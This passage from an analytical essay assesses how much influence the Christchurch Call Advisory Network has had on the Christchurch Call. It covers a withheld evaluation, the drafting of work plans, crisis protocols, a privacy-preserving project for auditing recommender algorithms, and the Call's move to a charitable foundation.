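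The vote also set a precedent. Supporters learned that they could keep an unwelcome assessment from the public by warning about future relations, and CCAN would have to expect the same warning after any later evaluation. The argument for preserving access has no obvious limit, because there will always be future meetings that CCAN wants to attend.

The Internet Governance Project concluded that CCAN's independence had been "fatally compromised". That seems too strong, because the network was still willing to criticise the Call's supporters in public. In October 2024 the Christchurch Call Advisory Network (2024) issued a statement on the war in Gaza that criticised governments and technology companies, among others, for acting inconsistently with the Call's commitments. But that statement was not a detailed assessment of how well one government had kept its promises, which the majority had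 agreed to withhold.

On balance, the majority had a good case for delaying the reports but a weaker one for leaving them unpublished. CCAN could have corrected any mistakes and, where the objections were about judgement, printed each supporter's reply beside its own assessment so that readers could decide. It is not known whether members considered this. Some governments might still have stopped engaging with CCAN, and how much that mattered would depend on what its access was achieving.

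### The evaluation that was supposed to follow

The Call's leaders met later in November 2023. A spokesperson for the Call told Newstalk ZB that the leaders' joint statement had endorsed work on "a multistakeholder process" to evaluate the community's work against the commitments, and to be more open about the Call's impact. The spokesperson said this would draw on insights from CCAN's pilot.

CCAN had designed the pilot alone, but in a multistakeholder process, governments and companies would have helped decide how to assess themselves. They might have cooperated more readily and found it harder to disown the conclusions. They could also have steered the process away from awkward questions or from naming individual supporters. In describing the process, the spokesperson did not say whether anyone would publish a separate result for each supporter.

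It is unclear whether the process was ever built. When New Zealand's prime minister, Christopher Luxon, and Macron announced the Christchurch Call Foundation in May 2024, they said it would coordinate and support the work of governments, companies and civil society, but did not mention evaluation. Two months later, Wolbers (2024) welcomed the move to a foundation in *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding*, but still wanted some of the new money to pay for greater capacity to hold supporters to their commitments. Wolbers named Meta and Microsoft among the companies whose contributions the foundation would rely on. Both had been among the ten supporters in CCAN's pilot, so if the foundation ran a new evaluation, it would have to assess some of its own funders.

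## How much influence have civil society groups had?

By late 2021 CCAN's members were meeting officials every month and speaking at leaders' summits, but a group can have that much access without changing any decisions. Influence means that a government, a company or the Secretariat decided something differently because of what civil society groups said. Good evidence would be a draft that changed in response to their advice, or an official who credited it.

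The clearest example of civil society influence is the creation of CCAN in response to complaints about the 2019 drafting. The Internet Governance Project wrote that New Zealand had "responded admirably to these concerns", even as it announced its withdrawal.

A search for documented changes will miss some influence. Officials may drop an idea because they expect CCAN to object, and advice given in a private meeting leaves little record. It can also be hard to tell whose advice led to a change. The EU's 2021 law on terrorist content ruled out compulsory filters after CCAN members had appealed to European governments, but so many other groups were lobbying that the result can't be attributed to CCAN.

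### Setting priorities

The Call's leaders met online in May 2021 to agree a work plan for the coming year. According to MFAT, 34 governments, eight companies and 30 civil society organisations took part. Strickland, who had criticised the 2019 process as closed, spoke for CCAN. In an InternetNZ release, she described the summit as the end of "a few weeks of intense collaboration" on the plan. Civil society had therefore helped to prepare the plan, a much larger role than it had in preparing the Call itself.

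The plan covered four areas: building the Call's community, transparency, crisis response and algorithms. Civil society groups had been asking for more transparency and a more diverse community since 2019, so they may have helped put those two areas in the plan. The other two match priorities Ardern named a few days before the summit, crisis management and a better understanding of harmful algorithms (Aviation & Defence Universe, 2021). The joint work had been going on for some time by then, so her priorities could also reflect what CCAN had said. Without an earlier draft of the plan, outsiders can't tell who proposed what.

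One member, ICT4Peace, claimed some influence over the consultation that preceded the summit. It wrote that the consultation's final report "echoes some of" its own suggestions, though other participants may have suggested the same things.

In April 2023 the Christchurch Call Advisory Network (CCAN) listed four priorities: algorithmic transparency and audits, "positive interventions" in response to extremist content, community building, and a crisis protocol. Three of these match areas in the 2021 plan. CCAN presented them as the priorities of the whole Call community, so the list is better evidence that the community agreed than that governments adopted CCAN's agenda. General transparency reporting was a separate area in the 2021 plan but was not on the 2023 list, although CCAN's co-chair Rahman had asked governments for more of it seven months earlier.

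The word "audits" is stronger than anything in MFAT's summary of the 2021 plan, which referred to "building understanding" of how algorithms and extremist networks interact. A company can help build understanding by publishing a paper about its own systems, without letting anyone else check them as an audit would.

### Speaking to leaders

The September 2022 summit in New York was an unscripted round table. Badii and colleagues, CCAN's co-chairs at the time, thought the format recognised the importance of every part of the Call's community. It probably gave civil society a better chance to exert influence than prepared speeches would have, since a prime minister or company president might have to answer a point on the spot.

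The main announcements, however, were new funding for research on algorithms, for GIFCT and for a Tech Against Terrorism platform that analyses terrorist content. Governments and companies must have settled most of this before the summit. The co-chairs welcomed the announcements but asked that civil society and affected communities help design such policies. They also welcomed the leaders' promise to "increase outreach" to communities harmed by terrorism. CCAN members had wanted this since 2019, so it is the most likely sign of their influence at the summit, though the co-chairs did not claim credit for it.

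Speaking at a summit is also less useful if the companies concerned stay away. Meta and Google sent nobody to the next summit, in Paris in November 2023. Witton (2023) reports in *Dame Jacinda Ardern's Christchurch Call grows* that Macron said this showed "they don't want to play anymore".

At that summit the Call admitted the platforms Discord and Vimeo, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies that make the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT. It also added seven partner organisations and 11 CCAN members. Witton's report does not explain who approved the new companies, and there is no public evidence that CCAN had a vote or that its advice affected the decision.

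The Call's 2019 commitments for companies are mostly about uploads, livestreams and removals, so they suit a video site such as Vimeo much better than a company whose main product generates text. Someone had to work out what Anthropic and OpenAI were promising to do. CCAN would have had useful questions to ask about this, because it exists to advise on how to implement the commitments.

### Crisis response

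New Zealand's foreign ministry lists three protocols for responding to an attack that spreads online: the Call's own, one run by industry and a European one. It describes them as forming a communications network "between Governments and companies", without mentioning civil society.

According to Witton, the Call's protocol has been used at least twice in New Zealand. Officials used it after the terrorist attack in New Lynn, a suburb of Auckland, and again during the occupation of Parliament's grounds, after an alternative outlet tried to circulate a conspiracy video, made overseas, about the Christchurch attack. The second case was harder because, although a conspiracy video can contain footage of the murders, which is a strong reason to remove it, governments and companies were also dealing with a media outlet in the middle of a political protest. An adviser on free expression would be most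 useful in a case like this.

In 2022 Badii and colleagues asked for "much more civil society involvement" in this work and for an assessment of how the protocols affected human rights at every stage of an incident. CCAN still listed crisis response as a priority in April 2023. That November, the leaders promised to update the protocols because of a surge in terrorist content from the war between Israel and Hamas, but Witton's account of the promise doesn't describe any role for CCAN in the update. No protocol change is documented as having come from CCAN's advice.

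There are practical reasons to keep the group small when companies have to act within hours. CCAN has more than 50 members, who are in different time zones and disagree about how much content to remove. These reasons don't apply to a review held a month later, when CCAN could look at what companies had deleted and whether any of it should have stayed up.

### The work on algorithms

The Call's largest known research project is the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes. It concerns recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos each user sees. A recommender learns from what a user clicks on, but the user can only click on what it has shown them. The worry is that this loop could lead some people towards narrower and more extreme material.

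Academics had a well-documented part in starting the project. In *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022) described their work for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that brings AI experts together to advise governments. They had concluded that the best methods for studying recommenders were available only inside the companies, so they proposed that companies use those methods to find out whether recommenders changed users' attitudes to TVEC. They spent a year discussing a pilot with companies, governments, GIFCT and the Call's own group on algorithms. They wrote that the project announced in September 2022 was "of the kind we advocate".

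This is the best example of people outside government and industry affecting what the Call did, but they worked through a different organisation. The report's acknowledgements name Paul Ash and another New Zealand official, British officials and members of a GIFCT working group. They do not mention CCAN, although some of its members may have taken part in the Call's discussions.

CCAN was not a partner in the project either. The partners were New Zealand, the United States, Twitter, Microsoft and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for studying private data. The project was to cost about US$1.5 million over nine months, according to the announcement reproduced in AmCham New Zealand's *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (2022). New Zealand and Microsoft paid for it, according to RNZ (2022). The wider Call community, which includes CCAN, was to have "periodic briefings"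 and a chance to discuss how to use the software. If the tools worked, the whole community could use them. OpenMined is a civil society organisation in the broad sense, but its job was to build the tools, and it did not represent the groups that had been asking for audits.

Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, explain how the first phase worked at Dailymotion, a French video platform:

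1. Dailymotion put its data on a secure server and gave the outside researchers mock data to practise on.
2. The researchers proposed a question and wrote the code to answer it.
3. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and allowed the code to run.
4. The researchers received the answer without ever seeing the underlying data.

Researchers studied whether Dailymotion's algorithm favoured suggestive videos and found it did not do so disproportionately. A similar study at LinkedIn examined how the site distributed job advertisements across industries. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly.

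These were useful tests of the software, but they covered suggestive videos and job advertisements, not terrorist content. When the project began, CCAN's co-chairs had asked what content the researchers would examine, given that the Call had no agreed definition of terrorism or violent extremism. The published examples did not require one. The co-chairs had also warned that research alone would not be enough, and said they wanted it to improve companies' policies and users' safety. Neither account of the first phase describes a platform changing its algorithm as a result.

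The project only partly met CCAN's demand for audits. Outsiders examined real company data, which they can rarely do, but the companies could refuse any question. The Call can't require companies to cooperate with important research they would rather decline, but Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could. The leaders announced another US$1.3 million in funding and technical support in November 2023, and in 2025 the participants still hoped to turn the project into a global research network, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025).

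### The move to a foundation

The leaders' meeting of November 2023 also endorsed a plan for New Zealand and France to build a "resilient Secretariat", according to Siasat Daily's *Launch of Christchurch Call Foundation*. Luxon and Macron announced the resulting Christchurch Call Foundation in May 2024. New Zealand taxpayer funding for the Call ended on 30 June, and Ardern stayed on as the Call's patron.

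Wolbers reports several explanations from critics for the Call's change to a non-profit: Ardern's party had lost the 2023 election, the technology industry had lost interest, or the Call had disappointed people. Wolbers saw some truth in these but still favoured the change, arguing that governments would find a non-profit harder to dominate and that companies would have more reason to take the Call seriously if they helped pay for it.

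Wolbers gives the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions and once employed Wolbers. Meta has paid more than $280 million towards the board and carried out 71% of its recommendations. That is a respectable share, but Meta still decides which recommendations to ignore, which makes the example less reassuring. CCAN has no comparable published count of its advice and what happened to it.

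The Foundation registered as a charity on 27 May 2024. According to Charities Services, New Zealand's charity regulator, it had an income of NZ$3,722,406 and spent NZ$2,253,742 in the year to 31 March 2025, a surplus of almost NZ$1.5 million. The register's summary does not break the income down by donor.

Luxon and Macron said that members of the Call community and philanthropic donors had pledged money. One of those donors is the Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation. Carnegie Corporation's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* lists a 12-month grant from December 2024 to support the launch and a 24-month grant from March 2026 to expand the Foundation's work. The second grant covers crisis response, tools against algorithmic radicalisation and talks on online safety. Carnegie does not state the amounts or mention CCAN.

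It is unclear who appoints the Foundation's board. The charity register restricts the officers' details and has no documents, such as a trust deed, that might explain how people join or leave the board. CCAN may have been consulted about the appointments, but there is no public sign that it had a formal role in them.

### Badiei's case for copying ICANN

Badiei, the former CCAN co-chair, wanted the Foundation to learn from the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. ICANN also began with ties to a government. It had a contract with the US government until October 2016, when responsibility passed to the businesses, technical experts, civil society groups and others who take part in its work.

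Before the contract ended, these groups clarified their roles in ICANN's bylaws and agreed on ways to hold the organisation to account. They also help choose its board, through a nominating committee and by appointing some members directly. Badiei, a member of ICANN's group for non-commercial interests, writes that civil society would have been easy to set aside without a clear role.

Badiei made four requests of the Call:

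- New Zealand and France should treat the change as a transfer to the whole community, and not just to a private foundation.
- The Foundation should define the roles of governments, companies and civil society.
- Its governing rules should give civil society a clear role, backed by a formal commitment to work with CCAN.
- The community should have a say in choosing the board and, in time, be able to nominate and elect its members.

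Wolbers also cites ICANN, but to show that a project started by a government can become independent of it. Badiei's account is more useful on how to do this, because ICANN's members settled their roles before the US government ended its oversight. The Foundation had already taken over the Call when Badiei was asking for such roles to be written down.

The main weakness in the comparison is that ICANN makes binding policy. Companies that run or sell domain names must follow its rules under their contracts, so its board members have real power over the industry. The Foundation's board can't order India to change a law or Meta to restore a video. It can decide how to spend the money, what the staff work on and whom they invite. Those decisions matter to CCAN, but winning a vote on them would not make any supporter keep its promises.

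Supporters of the Call can also leave much more easily than companies that sell domain names, which can't do much business outside ICANN's system. Meta and Google missed a summit without obvious consequences. If civil society used board seats to push through demanding rules, the companies could stop attending or stop paying.

Even so, clear rules could have helped in the dispute over CCAN's unpublished evaluation by guaranteeing CCAN's right to publish and barring the Secretariat from discouraging publication. Governments could still have threatened to stop talking to CCAN, but the Secretariat would have had to defend CCAN's right to publish.

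The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that works on human rights online, is a closer match for the Call in this respect. Its advisory network also gives governments advice they are free to ignore, but it has written terms of reference and fixed terms of office. It invited applications for a fifth group of advisers to serve from 2026 to 2028. An organisation can therefore give its advisers a defined role without having binding powers. A defined role was probably the easiest of Badiei's requests to grant.

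### CCAN since the handover

CCAN continued to criticise supporters after the Foundation took over. In October 2024 it issued a statement on the war in Gaza, and a few days later Kayyali (2024), one of its founding co-chairs, published a sharper one, *Christchurch Call Signatories Must Live Up To Their Commitments to Human Rights*. Kayyali accused the United States, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Google of acting against the Call's commitment to human rights, writing in a personal capacity while still on CCAN's core committee.

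Some of the criticism was about moderation, including Meta's treatment of Arabic and Palestinian posts. Much of it was about other issues, such as American arms supplies and Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract for Google and Amazon to provide cloud services to the Israeli government and military. A company could reply that the Call is about online content, not cloud contracts. Kayyali's case against those contracts is stronger where it relies on the UN's principles on business and human rights, which cover all of a company's operations. There is no documented change by any of the five in response.

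CCAN has been much less visible since. It was still adding members in April 2025 but seems to have made no public statement after the one on Gaza. It may still be advising the Foundation in private. The Foundation is active, and Carnegie's money is due to last until 2028. But there is no public evidence from 2025 or 2026 that CCAN changed a decision, or of the formal commitment that Badiei wanted.

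### Access, appearances and scope

People who took part in the Call disagree more about the value of civil society's involvement than about what happened. WITNESS credited New Zealand with good-faith efforts to include civil society, and the co-chairs called their treatment at the 2022 summit "an important first step". The Internet Governance Project, which had been in many of the same discussions, saw only an appearance of accountability. The co-chairs' view fairly describes the summit, but on decisions, the lack of any documented change since then mostly supports the Internet Governance Project's view.

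Critics outside the network are more concerned about the Call's scope. Howell objected that it had expanded from terrorist content into artificial intelligence, the promotion of human rights online and the conflict in Gaza. Some of this was already in the 2019 text, which included human rights, a free and open internet, and a review of algorithms. The work on generative AI is newer, though extremists can use the technology to make the kind of material the Call is meant to eliminate.

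Hanne claimed, without giving evidence, that the Call had added "gender critical activism" to its list of concerns. Hanne also complained that the Call did not answer directly to New Zealand's parliament. Moving it to a private foundation saved taxpayers money but did not fix this.

Civil society may have helped to widen the Call's scope. In 2019 the Association for Progressive Communications asked leaders to address violent misogyny and anti-LGBTIQ extremism, and CCAN members later ran a project on dehumanising speech, which often falls well short of terrorism. Neither Howell nor Hanne, who would both regret such an effect, attributes the wider scope to CCAN. If that link were shown, it would be the network's largest documented effect on the Call.
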